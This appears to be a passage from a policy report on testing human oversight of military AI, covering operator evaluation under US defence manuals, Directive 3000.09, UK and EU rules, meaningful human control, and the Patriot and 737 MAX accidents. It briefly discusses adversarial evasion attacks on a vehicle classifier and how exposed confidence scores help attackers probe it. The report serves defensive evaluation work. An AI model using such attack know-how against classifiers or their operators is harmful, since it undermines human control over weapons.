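| Recovery (Manual 5000.99) | Testers evaluate how well and how quickly they respond | Testers evaluate how well and how quickly they respond |

The missing requirement in the third row matters because an operator who knows an attack is coming will watch more closely than usual. Without a record of who knew, nobody can tell how much a good detection rate depended on the warning.

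The two manuals also differ on who might detect an attack. Reports under Manual 5000.99 must state whether each detection was automated, manual or reported by a user, and which detections were false. Manual 5000.103 gives cyber defenders and automatic monitoring, but not users, as examples of how a team discovers an attack. Yet it directs test teams to identify signs of compromise so that "operators and defenders" can mitigate weaknesses that nobody can fix. Operators may then become the safeguard against a known vulnerability, and a programme that relies on them in this way needs to test whether they recognise those signs during a normal shift.

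A programme could plausibly satisfy all three manuals by attacking the model in a laboratory and only the network in the field. Its operators would then experience a network outage during testing, but never a false label from the model. The manuals allow a better test, in which testers carry out an evasion attack during a realistic mission and log what the users report, but do not describe it explicitly. The Pentagon's 2024 HSI framework offers little help because the cybersecurity cell in its certification table is empty.

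More detailed guidance comes from the Pentagon's Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation Guidebook. According to Standard, version 3.0 came out in June 2025 and replaced the earlier six phases with a repeating cycle of tests and fixes. The guidebook had reached version 3.1 by March 2026, according to the change record in the Department of War's *DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026). No chapter or appendix title in the outline of version 3.0 mentions operators, although system operators are in the working group that plans the tests. The outline also includes a separate online appendix on AI-enabled systems, which Standard expected in August 2025.

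Standard's eight example requirements for the dispatch system show how easily a specification can omit the user. One is to "detect and report anomalous system behavior", but none states what a dispatcher should be able to notice. Testers measure a system against its requirements, so a team that wants evidence about dispatchers would have to get a requirement added while the programme is still writing the specification.

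### When security controls get in the operator's way

Requiring a login can make an emergency stop useless. Suppose an operator needs four seconds to notice and understand that a machine is doing something dangerous and one second to press the stop, and harm will follow after ten seconds. If the stop requires a card and a PIN that take eight seconds, the machine stops too late, after 13 seconds. Testers who leave the consoles logged in for convenience will measure five seconds and miss the problem.

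One solution is to let anyone at the console stop the machine and require a login only to restart it. An intruder could then stop it too, which may be acceptable for a slow ground vehicle that is safe when it stands still. It is much less acceptable for an aircraft in flight or a ship's missile defences during an attack. Designers of those systems could control who enters the room instead of who presses the button, or make the button put the machine into a simpler mode. The same analysis should cover both the login delay and the harm an intruder could do, which is one use of a joint safety and security argument.

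Automatic screen locks cause a similar conflict. A console that locks after five minutes without input suits an office, but an operator watching a quiet video feed may touch nothing for an hour. The crew may respond by sharing one person's card or finding a way to keep the session open. These workarounds create the accidental exposure the lock was meant to prevent, and the log may attribute one operator's decisions to another.

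The classifier's confidence scores can help an operator recognise a guess, but they can also help an adversary who can query the system, because changes in the score reveal which inputs come closest to fooling it. A programme could show the scores on the operator's screen and withhold them from outside connections. But a neighbouring unit that receives only the labels would then, like the school bus operator, have no sign that a label was a guess.

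Defensive actions can do harm as well. Reports under Manual 5000.99 must include any negative effects of these actions on operations. In the detection example, if defenders disconnected the classifier for two hours after each of the 61 reports, the unit would lose 122 hours of service, 98 of them to false alarms. If the unit has someone to spare, defenders could instead keep the classifier running and have a second person check the labels while they investigate.

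In Standard's dispatch example, epoxy blocks the terminals' USB ports, and the analysis gives attacks through them the lowest technical rating, 1 out of 5. Nobody was meant to use those ports, so blocking them doesn't affect normal work. But when the network fails, the crew can't load a map from a memory stick instead. They need another way to find the address, and testers should watch them do it with the network off.

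## Human judgement and responsibility in ethical evaluation

An operator who finds the controls easy to use and notices tampering may still be unable to answer for a decision to fire. Safety engineers need to know how many wrong labels the operator stops. Ethical evaluators also need to know whether the operator made a decision or only confirmed the machine's proposal, understood enough to decide, and could fairly be blamed if the unit fired on a school bus.

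An operator's accuracy doesn't measure their judgement. If a classifier is right 99.9 per cent of the time, an operator who approves every label without looking will have an excellent record but exercise no judgement. Another operator may study the video, weigh the danger to bystanders and still make the wrong decision.

### The five US principles

The US principles for military AI began as a proposal in *AI Principles*, by the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers. The defense secretary adopted a version of them in February 2020, and the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), repeats the adopted principles in full. The classifier questions in the table are invented.

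| Principle | The department's commitment | A question about the vehicle classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Its personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | Who decided that a unit may act on a label? |
| Equitable | It takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Does the classifier mislabel civilian vehicles more often in one region than in another? |
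| Traceable | Relevant personnel understand the technology well enough, and can audit its data, design and documentation | Does the operator know that it always guesses? |
| Reliable | Each AI capability has well-defined uses, and testing covers those uses throughout its life | Do the approved uses include dusk? |
| Governable | It builds AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or deactivate | Can the crew switch it off when the labels go wrong? |

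The board had written that "human beings" should exercise judgement and remain responsible. The adopted text instead refers to the department's own personnel, so it doesn't clearly cover a contractor's engineer who left out the "unknown" label.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Directive 3000.09 also requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department has no rule that a person must approve every shot, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, though many people read the directive that way. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the required judgement concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and need not involve manual control. A commander who chooses the area, the hours and the kind of target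 before launch may therefore satisfy the directive.

The US government has deliberately left the "appropriate" level of human judgement undefined, arguing that it varies with the weapon and the situation. This is reasonable for a policy that covers both a ship's missile defences and a drone over a town, but it gives testers no threshold. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks. The swarm launches 20 minutes after the sighting, and the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. It is unclear whether the commander's approval still covers a search for each tank separately, because the commander exercised judgement about a situation that has since changed.

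The directive's more specific provisions require an interface that trained operators can readily understand, that shows the system's status, and that gives clear procedures for turning functions on and off. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. A classifier that only labels video from an unarmed drone could therefore fall outside it, even if a unit fires based on those labels. The five principles would still apply, because the department adopted them for its AI in general.

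### Their status in December 2026

Both the judgement requirement and the five principles still appear to be in force, but the principles have lost much of their support among senior leaders. In the AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January, the Department of War (2026) promised "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" about responsible AI. Hegseth said in a speech that "gone are the days of equitable AI", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Responsible AI would now mean "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department.

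The strategy neither names nor cancels the five principles, but it orders the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it. It also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The principles are policy, so the board could apparently waive them. Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI and ethics among the "blockers" that the strategy would remove. The strategy's own list of blockers doesn't mention ethics, but it includes test and evaluation, which is where someone would have to check that a system meets the principles. The strategy also directs the department to buy AI on terms that permit "any lawful use", so any ethical limit stricter than the law would have to come from the department, not the supplier.

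"Equitable" is the most open to challenge of the five, though the test behind it is hard to object to. If the classifier mislabels buses twice as often in one province because its training pictures came from another, its output is neither equitable nor objectively truthful. A tester can report the error rates by province under either term.

The White House's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires a separate revision of the directive and a review every year. It calls for military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to "governable". Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command and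 not with outside regulators. But the sentence that keeps commanders "responsible and accountable" refers to obligations on free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, and doesn't settle who is accountable for a mistaken strike.

The update was still pending in July when Just Security published its analysis. No new version seems to have been announced by the start of December, so the 2023 text is still the one to test against. By law, the secretary must tell the defence committees of Congress about any change within 30 days.

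Congress may put the judgement requirement into statute. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Systems would have to provide a means of intervention, give the people in control enough monitoring data, and record how targets were selected. The draft would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. If enacted, the bill would make the requirement harder to waive, but committee approval does not make it law.

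### The British and European versions

The UK Ministry of Defence sets its rules for AI in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, issued in November 2024. Its standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, while the ministry's wider policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The US standard also uses the word "appropriate", which is open to interpretation. The five UK principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Understanding is a separate principle, whereas the US list places it under traceability. JSP 936 also provides for named senior officers who are responsible for AI in their part of the ministry. This makes it easier to identify who is accountable for a system, though an officer can hold that role without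 knowing how the system behaves, for example that its classifier always guesses.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For certain biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Article 26 requires an organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

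The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would cover a traffic authority's vehicle classifier but not an army's. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and policing. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws. These dates are worth checking against the current consolidated text.

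Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement by itself, since flawed advice misled even the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. A provider could put a warning in the manual and claim to have met that part of Article 14, but effective oversight depends on what people do when the output is wrong.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats began using the term "meaningful human control" in debates over autonomous weapons, mostly without defining it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gave it a philosophical definition with two conditions. The definition builds on an older theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they accept as their own.

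- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and understands that others may rightly hold that person responsible for them.

"System" here includes the people as well as the machine. If the commander's reason is that nobody should fire on civilians, and the unit holds fire when a bus drives into view because it is a bus, the system has tracked that reason, regardless of whether a person or the machine recognised the bus. An approval button is neither necessary nor sufficient for this tracking. A minefield-clearing robot in a fenced area may track its users' reasons for hours with nobody touching the controls. A crew that approves every label may be responding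 only to the label and not to the commander's reason.

Tracing in the philosophical sense resembles the US principle of traceability, but it succeeds only if it also leads to a person who understood the risk and whose job was to deal with it. An investigator with complete logs can trace a wrong label back to a batch of training pictures without finding such a person.

Both conditions are matters of degree, and the definition gives no threshold for either. Critics can fairly complain that the phrase "relevant moral reasons" obscures disagreement about whose reasons count. For example, a commander may accept a risk to bystanders that the people living beside the road would not.

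### Three seconds to approve a target

In a hypothetical case, the classifier now proposes targets for a weapon and shows the operator a label and a picture for each. The weapon fires only if the operator approves the target within three seconds. On paper, this is a strong form of control because a person decides on every shot.

Evaluators can test tracking by keeping the label the same and changing the fact that matters. In a hypothetical trial, operators see 200 proposals, all labelled as personnel carriers, but only half of the vehicles are carriers and the rest are buses and lorries.

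| Time allowed | Real carriers approved | Other vehicles approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 96 of 100 | 88 of 100 | 8 points |
| 20 seconds | 95 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 80 points |

When operators have three seconds to decide, their approval depends almost entirely on the label. They stop 12 of the 100 wrong shots, but the system barely responds to the difference between a bus and a military vehicle. With 20 seconds, it responds strongly to that difference, although the person, the screen and the button are the same in both rows.

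Three seconds is sometimes long enough. An experienced operator with a sharp picture might recognise a bus in half a second, while a tired one with a blurred picture might still not recognise it after a minute. The time needed also depends on how much other people have already decided. If a ship's captain has established that no friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby, an operator may need only to confirm that an object is fast and approaching. The tracking then depends mostly on the captain's earlier decision, which is reliable only while the facts behind it hold.

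Tracing requires evaluators to look beyond the operator. An operator who believes that the classifier can answer "I don't know" doesn't understand its effects. The commander who set the three-second limit may be a better candidate, if they know from the trial results that 88 of the 100 wrong proposals were approved. But the commander may know only that the classifier is 95 per cent accurate, while the engineers who know about the buses may think that somebody has ample time to check every picture. In that case tracing fails, even though every shot has a named approver, because the necessary knowledge is divided among these people and none of them has enough of it to answer for the outcome.

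### The argument against blaming the operator

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish describes how a person with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The case for excusing such an operator can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

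1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if others could reasonably expect them to prevent it, or if it was their own fault that they couldn't.
2. Others can reasonably expect an operator to prevent a wrong shot only if the operator has enough time, information, training and authority to reject the machine's proposal.
3. This operator lacked at least one of these, through no fault of his or her own.
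4. Therefore it is unfair to blame this operator for the wrong shot.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Some will reject the second, arguing that the three-second operator could always let the time run out, and that someone who can't tell whether a vehicle is a bus shouldn't approve a strike on it. This argument is persuasive when holding fire would do little harm, but much less so when the object on the screen may be a missile heading for a crowded barracks, because then doing nothing may also kill people. It also assumes that operators know when they can't tell, and the school bus operator doesn't know this.

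The third premise is often false. In Tempe, the Uber operator was looking at her phone instead of the road. Her inattention was partly her own fault, but it was also a predictable result of how Uber had arranged the job, so the argument would reduce her share of the blame without removing it. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The legal outcome placed much more of the responsibility on her than the investigators' account of the causes did.

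Military tradition gives a reason to doubt the first premise, because officers answer for what their units do whether or not they could have prevented it. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy, and he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. He now argues that AI should inform such decisions but never make them in close ground combat.

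Ramos's example is strong evidence that a person can take responsibility for a reasonable mistake, but weaker evidence that others should blame him for it. Answering for a decision means explaining it, accepting an inquiry and helping to put things right, and an army can expect that of an officer who did nothing wrong. Ramos also had real authority, knew the people advising him and could have asked them to look again. An operator with three seconds to decide and only a label to go on is far less able to answer for the decision.

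A last, practical objection is that if the operator is excused and nobody else understood the whole system, there may be no one left to blame, and the next designer will have little reason to be careful. But excusing the operator doesn't excuse the designers and commanders, who are usually the only people who could have allowed more time. Showing that they are guilty requires separate evidence about what they knew.

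### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 one destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In the first case the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary lists several causes. The classification rules covered missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the threat in Iraq required. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited information about the surrounding airspace. They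 had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had little practice recognising false alarms.

This case is hard because the crew had about a minute to decide and the authority to hold fire, and if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The argument for excusing them therefore has to rest on information and training, not on a lack of time, as it could for the three-second operator. They believed that a missile was coming straight at them, and their instructors had taught them to trust the system. That seems enough to excuse most of what they did, though a critic could reply that a minute was long enough to call another unit.

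Identifying one guilty person elsewhere is no easier. Different people wrote the classification rules, designed the course, deployed the battery without its equipment and maintained the Tornado. Each could have thought that another safeguard would catch a mistake. The tracing condition would be met only if someone had known both that the rules were broad and that crews would rarely question them.

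The second shooting involved even less of a decision. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready in case it was real. The officer apparently meant to keep the option of firing, but the system was in automatic firing mode and fired once the launchers were ready. Blaming the officer for the shot would require evidence that he or she knew, or should have known, what the order would do in that mode.

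Requiring crews to hold fire whenever they were unsure would not have been safe, because Patriots also intercepted real Iraqi missiles in the same war. However, testers could have shown crews friendly aircraft that the system had classified as missiles and counted how many the crews engaged, which might have exposed the weakness before the war. In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the updated Directive 3000.09 would prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

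### What can be tested and what has to be judged

Directive 3000.09 tells two senior officials to turn the five principles into "concrete, testable requirements". That is possible for part of each principle.

| Requirement | What testers can measure | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate human judgement | Whether operators' decisions change when the relevant facts change | How much judgement this weapon and mission call for |
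| Responsible | Whether the people in charge know their duties and the system's error rates | Who deserves blame, and who is liable in law |
| Equitable | Error rates by region and kind of vehicle | Which differences are unacceptable |
| Traceable | Whether operators can predict the output and investigators can reconstruct it | How much understanding is enough |
| Reliable | Failure rates within the approved uses | Whether those uses and failure rates are acceptable |
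| Governable | How often and how fast operators notice a fault and stop the system | Which behaviour is bad enough to require a stop |

A checklist can blur the distinction between evidence and judgement. The Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of its responsible AI toolkit, includes the question of whether end users can "appropriately understand" how the system produces its outputs and what they mean. A programme manager can answer yes without asking any users. It would be better to report that, say, 17 of 20 operators correctly predicted the label for an unfamiliar vehicle, and let a reviewer decide whether 17 is enough.

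Lawyers have to make some of these judgements. Whether an attack was lawful depends partly on what the commander knew and could reasonably have found out, and a test score can inform that assessment but not replace it. Other judgements are moral, such as how many wrong approvals a commander may accept to stop more missiles. An ethics assurance argument can set out these judgements beside the evidence so that other people can challenge them.

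Reviewers should set the threshold before they see the results, because afterwards it is tempting to call whatever the operators achieved "appropriate". If they had required in advance that operators reject at least 90 of the 100 wrong proposals, the three-second design would have failed with 12 rejections and the 20-second design would have narrowly failed with 85.

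## Where the evaluations duplicate each other and what they miss

Ethical evaluators would run the trial with 200 target proposals to see whether operators exercise judgement. Safety engineers could use the same trial to measure a catch rate, and suitability testers could use it to check calibrated trust. If each group runs its own version, the programme pays for three trials and may learn little from the later ones. Alternatively, nobody may run the trial, because each group thinks it is another group's job.

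Two evaluations duplicate each other when they collect the same evidence for the same claim without adding independence. A gap is a claim or assumption about the operator that no evaluation tests, even though the overall judgement depends on it. The US defence documents contain both duplication and gaps, but they can't show how often testers repeat each other's work in practice.

### When a second test is worth running

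Under Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, testers deliberately measure a model's accuracy twice. The first test uses a dataset that developers and testers share. The operational test agency then uses an independent dataset that the developers never see. The repetition is useful because a developer could have tuned the model to the shared data, even unintentionally.

The manual has no similar rule for people. A crew that took part in developmental tests may remember the scenarios, which makes it rather like a dataset the developers have already seen. Testing that crew again for the ethical evaluation does not produce an independent result.

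Suppose two teams each ask 25 operators whether the classifier can decline to answer, and 80 per cent in each group know that it can't. Each result has a standard error of 8 percentage points. The standard error of their average is:

8 × √[(1 + r) / 2]

Here r is the correlation between the two results' errors. If the teams question different operators, r is about 0 and the standard error falls from 8 points to 5.7. If the second team questions the same 25 people, r is close to 1 and the standard error stays near 8.

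Recruiting new participants for a second test doesn't remove a bias that both samples share. For example, two teams that recruit different members of a "golden" crew will both overestimate what ordinary operators know. A second test is most useful when it changes whatever might have made the first misleading, such as the crew, the scenarios or the scoring.

Repeated testing can also distort the evidence, because testers can surprise a crew only once. If a safety team surprises a crew with a fault and an ethics team tests the same crew a week later, the crew will probably do better the second time, and a reviewer could mistake the improvement for confirmation.

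### Overlaps in Manual 5000.101

The manual's paragraph on operational testing covers human understanding in at least four places: traceability, items (d) and (e) of the human-machine integration list, and interpretability. The manual lists interpretability alongside safety and security and defines it as the degree to which people can interpret the model's decisions.

These requirements overlap only partly. A developer could demonstrate interpretability with engineers, but items (d) and (e) concern users, and traceability also covers people who audit the system. A trial in which ordinary operators predict and explain the classifier's labels would provide evidence for all four requirements, though auditors would need a separate check. The risk is that programme staff will submit the cheaper demonstration with engineers under all four headings because the headings are similar.

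Stopping the system also comes up twice, under governability and in item (f), on unexpected behaviour. Separate tests could show that a stop command halts a vehicle in one second and that operators recognise a fault within 20 seconds. Both results might look satisfactory, but if the fault causes harm after 15 seconds, the operator may stop the vehicle too late.

The manual tells test agencies to use all relevant data as fully as possible, including results from contractors and developmental testers, so a trial need not be repeated just because evaluations have similar headings. But it doesn't specify which team should collect operator evidence that several evaluations need.

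### The four evaluations side by side

The table compares the main operator measures across the four evaluations. It is based on the system safety standard, the test manuals, Directive 3000.09, the 2024 HSI framework and the February 2025 guidebook for developmental testers. "Measured" means a rule or guidance document directs testers to measure the item, or clearly implies that they should. "Assumed" means the evaluation depends on the item without such a direction, and a dash means neither. Some entries are a matter of judgement.

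| What the operator does or has | Safety | Suitability | Security | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understands what the outputs mean | Assumed | Measured | Assumed | Measured |
| Notices unexpected behaviour | Assumed | Measured | Measured | Measured |
| Stops the system in time | Measured | Measured | — | Measured |
| Has a manageable workload | Measured | Measured | — | Assumed |
| Has enough training | Measured | Measured | Assumed | Assumed |
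| Relies on the system only where it performs well | Assumed | Measured | — | Assumed |
| Can work when the system is down | Assumed | — | Measured | — |
| Recognises a plausible false output from an attacker | — | — | Assumed | — |
| Can still stop the system during an attack | Assumed | — | — | Assumed |
| Corrects errors equally well for everyone affected | — | — | — | Assumed |

In each of the first five rows, at least two evaluations measure the same thing, so work may be duplicated there. Some of the repetition may be useful, because operators can do well in one evaluation and poorly in another. Security testers record what operators notice during an attack, while suitability testers record what operators notice when a lens fogs up.

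Where one evaluation has a dash, another may already collect the measurement. For example, suitability testers have no specific instruction to measure how a crew works without the AI, but security testers already measure this when they study recovery from an attack. The other evaluations can use that result if the crew and conditions match.

The last three rows are gaps because at least one evaluation depends on the item and none is required to measure it. Each combines things that testers examine separately. A programme may know that 95 per cent of operators stop a vehicle in time in normal conditions, and that the vehicle keeps driving during most cyber attacks. Neither result shows whether operators can stop it when an attacker has jammed the link that carries the stop command.

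### Missing tests and assumptions without an owner

Sometimes a team knows what it has not tested. For example, it might have written down the claim that operators can stop a vehicle within five seconds at night, then lost its nighttime slot at the test range. The claim stays in the plan as untested, and the team can ask for more time or money.

An assumption that no team is assigned to check is harder to find because no plan lists it. Suppose an early design document says operators will have 20 seconds to check each label, and a safety engineer relies on that figure. A commander later shortens the time to three seconds, and the suitability testers measure only whether people find the screen easy to use. Every team can finish its plan without anyone checking whether operators catch errors in three seconds.

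Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, false readings from an angle-of-attack sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. In its safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter such a movement, and had rated the hazard "major", two levels below catastrophic.

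Boeing tested part of this assumption in a simulator. According to the NTSB's September 2019 recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing moved the simulated aircraft's stabiliser as MCAS would, but didn't simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement. The pilots therefore didn't experience the stall warning and the airspeed and altitude alerts that the same failure could produce. The accident crews faced several of these at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

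The training and the safety assessment both relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure as a runaway stabiliser and use the procedure they already had for it. The pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS before the first crash.

Boeing had tested how pilots responded to one effect of the failure, but the safety assessment depended on how they would respond to all its effects together. In a table like the one above, the safety entry for noticing unexpected behaviour might still have read "Measured". The NTSB recommended that the FAA require Boeing to consider every alert and indication that could affect the pilots' response. It also called for human factors experts to help develop better methods of validating such assumptions.

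### The guidebook's certification table

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook includes a table that matches problems with machine learning to the approvals they affect. Its row on human-machine teaming has these entries:

| Approval or check | Entry for human-machine teaming |
|---|---|
| Responsible AI | Governability |
| Safety | Concept of employment |
| Cybersecurity | None |
| Interoperability | Concept of employment, human factors |
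| Directive 3000.09 | Loss of control, unintended engagements |
| Airworthiness | Concept of employment |
| Data validation | None |
| Model validation | Operator trust, explainability |

The safety, interoperability and airworthiness approvals all depend on the concept of employment. If a unit decides that one operator will watch six video feeds instead of two, the evidence for all three could become out of date at once. The table shows this common dependence but does not list anyone as responsible for telling the three groups about the change.

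The entries for responsible AI and Directive 3000.09 are also similar, since both concern effective human control. According to the guidebook's accompanying text, safety engineers must also assess workload, fatigue, training requirements and human response times. Suitability testers need much of the same information.

The guidebook's text on human-machine interaction does not mention cybersecurity, which is consistent with the missing entry. Timing may explain the omission, because the guidebook leaves fuller treatment of cyber testing to a later document. The Department of War's Manual 5000.103, issued a year later, partly fills the gap by including operators in cyber testing.

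The table does connect attacks with human control in another row, where it lists "governability" as the responsible AI entry for adversarial vulnerability. An ethical evaluator therefore has a reason to ask whether the crew can stop a system under attack. But the evaluator will probably need security testers to stage the attack, and the security column gives them no reason to include the crew.

### HSI results as evidence for ethics

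The Pentagon's 2024 HSI framework maps its concepts to the department's ethical principles, so one HSI result may be useful in both evaluations. The connection is closest for governability, which the guidebook describes as "primarily a human-machine integration testing activity". The matching below is rough and based on the guidebook's descriptions, not the framework's own mapping.

| Principle | What to find out about operators | HSI concepts that help |
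|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Who decides, and with what information | Function allocation, information quality |
| Traceable | What they understand about the system | Mental models, boundary awareness, explainable AI, training quality |
| Reliable | Whether they keep to the approved uses | Boundary awareness, trust and reliance |
| Governable | Whether they can control it in realistic conditions | Situational awareness, workload, usability |
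| Equitable | Whether they correct errors equally well for everyone affected | None directly |

The guidebook's chapter on the concept of employment omits "equitable" from its list of principles. The chapter lists responsible, traceable, reliable and governable, then refers to responsibility and "the other four", although it lists only three others. Bias still appears in the certification table and the glossary, but mainly as a problem with data and models.

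Treating bias this way can miss unequal results that come from the operator. Suppose the classifier mislabels 5 per cent of vehicles in each of two provinces. Operators know the first province well and catch 80 per cent of the errors there, but only 50 per cent in the second. Uncaught errors then affect 1 per cent of vehicles in the first province and 2.5 per cent in the second. A bias test of the model would find no difference between the provinces, and a suitability test that averages their results would not show the difference in uncaught errors.

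Sharing the measurement, but not the ethical judgement, is the useful way to reduce duplicated work. This depends on the ethical evaluators agreeing beforehand that the trial will include the cases they care about.

### Generative AI and reinforcement learning

Manual 5000.101's exclusion of generative AI and reinforcement learning still seems to be in force, and the manual sets no date for ending it. The guidebook also leaves generative AI and a fuller discussion of reinforcement learning to future releases. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records the guidebook's original release in February 2025 and no later edition up to 8 April 2026.

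Use of the technology has grown much faster. GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). Many of them probably use it for office work, which doesn't need the same testing as a weapon. Still, the exclusion would be hard to defend by arguing that few people in the department use generative AI.

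The general rules still apply to language models, but the manual's list of eight human-machine items and its requirement for a human-machine teaming strategy do not. The suitability column has the most "Measured" entries in the overlap table, but this gap weakens it for language models, whose answers depend on what the user types.

There is a reasonable case for waiting, but it is stronger for measuring the model than for measuring the operator. Procedures designed for a classifier with a fixed list of labels may not work for a system that can write almost anything, and a poor test could create false confidence. But testers already know how to check whether instructions are adequate, whether a screen is usable and whether people notice planted errors in a summary.

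Reinforcement learning makes it harder to test whether operators react to unexpected behaviour, which is one of the eight items. According to the guidebook, a model trained this way makes a sequence of choices to achieve a goal, and there may be no known correct answer for each step. An operator who sees such a model send an aircraft away from its target can't easily tell a mistake from a useful detour. The test would therefore also have to measure how often operators interrupt a good plan.

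Evaluations can also miss problems in systems that combine several kinds of AI. Suppose a unit adds a language model that summarises the vehicle classifier's labels. Testers might follow the manual carefully for the classifier and its original screen, while operators read only the summary. If the summary turns a label with a score of 0.26 into "one personnel carrier approaching", the operator does not see the uncertainty that testers had confirmed was visible.

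### What audits say about practice

The 2024 HSI framework says that HSI is often an afterthought and that test processes are siloed. These are informed judgements by people who work on testing, not measurements, but government audits lend them some support.

GAO's December 2025 review of weapons testing examined department-wide policies and documents from eight programmes. The policies generally did not require testers to keep collecting feedback from users, except in some faster ways of buying equipment. The Air Force and Navy test plans it reviewed did not explain how continuing feedback would be used in testing. Officials from nearly half of the programmes said they had not consulted testers while writing the acquisition strategy, the plan for developing and buying the system.

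Involving testers late can contribute to both problems. If they arrive after the contract is signed, it may be too late to require the logs that would let one trial serve several evaluations. Air Force test officials told GAO that, historically, they didn't usually share findings with programmes until the reports were signed. A team that needs operator evidence sooner may have to repeat the work or proceed without it. These consequences are plausible, but GAO did not count repeated trials, and the eight programmes included conventional aircraft and ships as well as newer technology.

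A more recent audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), reported that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer faced collaboration and workforce problems in putting responsible AI into practice. GAO recommended that the officer define the roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency of the forum meant to resolve responsible AI issues. The department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February, so the forum could have a lot to coordinate.

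Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials acknowledged that projects do not always adhere closely to the guidelines. This is evidence that a requirement marked "Measured" in a table may not be measured in practice. The acknowledgement does not show how many projects skipped operator tests, or which ones.

The cost of duplication is even less clear, and no reliable public figure seems to exist. According to GAO's 2025 review, the Defense Science Board, an advisory committee, recommended that officials take account of checks made before a formal programme begins, partly to avoid repetition. But GAO did not set out to measure duplicated operator evidence in that review.

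The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), the May order to shrink DOT&E, stated that cutting staff and removing "redundant" and other non-essential functions would save more than $300 million a year. The memorandum neither listed the redundant functions nor explained the calculation, so the figure is not an estimate of the cost of duplication, though it is the figure most likely to be mistaken for one. GAO's staffing figures show a cut of 59 authorised civilian posts. Even at a generous $300,000 each, those posts would account for less than $18 million, so most of the claimed saving would have to come from contracts and other spending.

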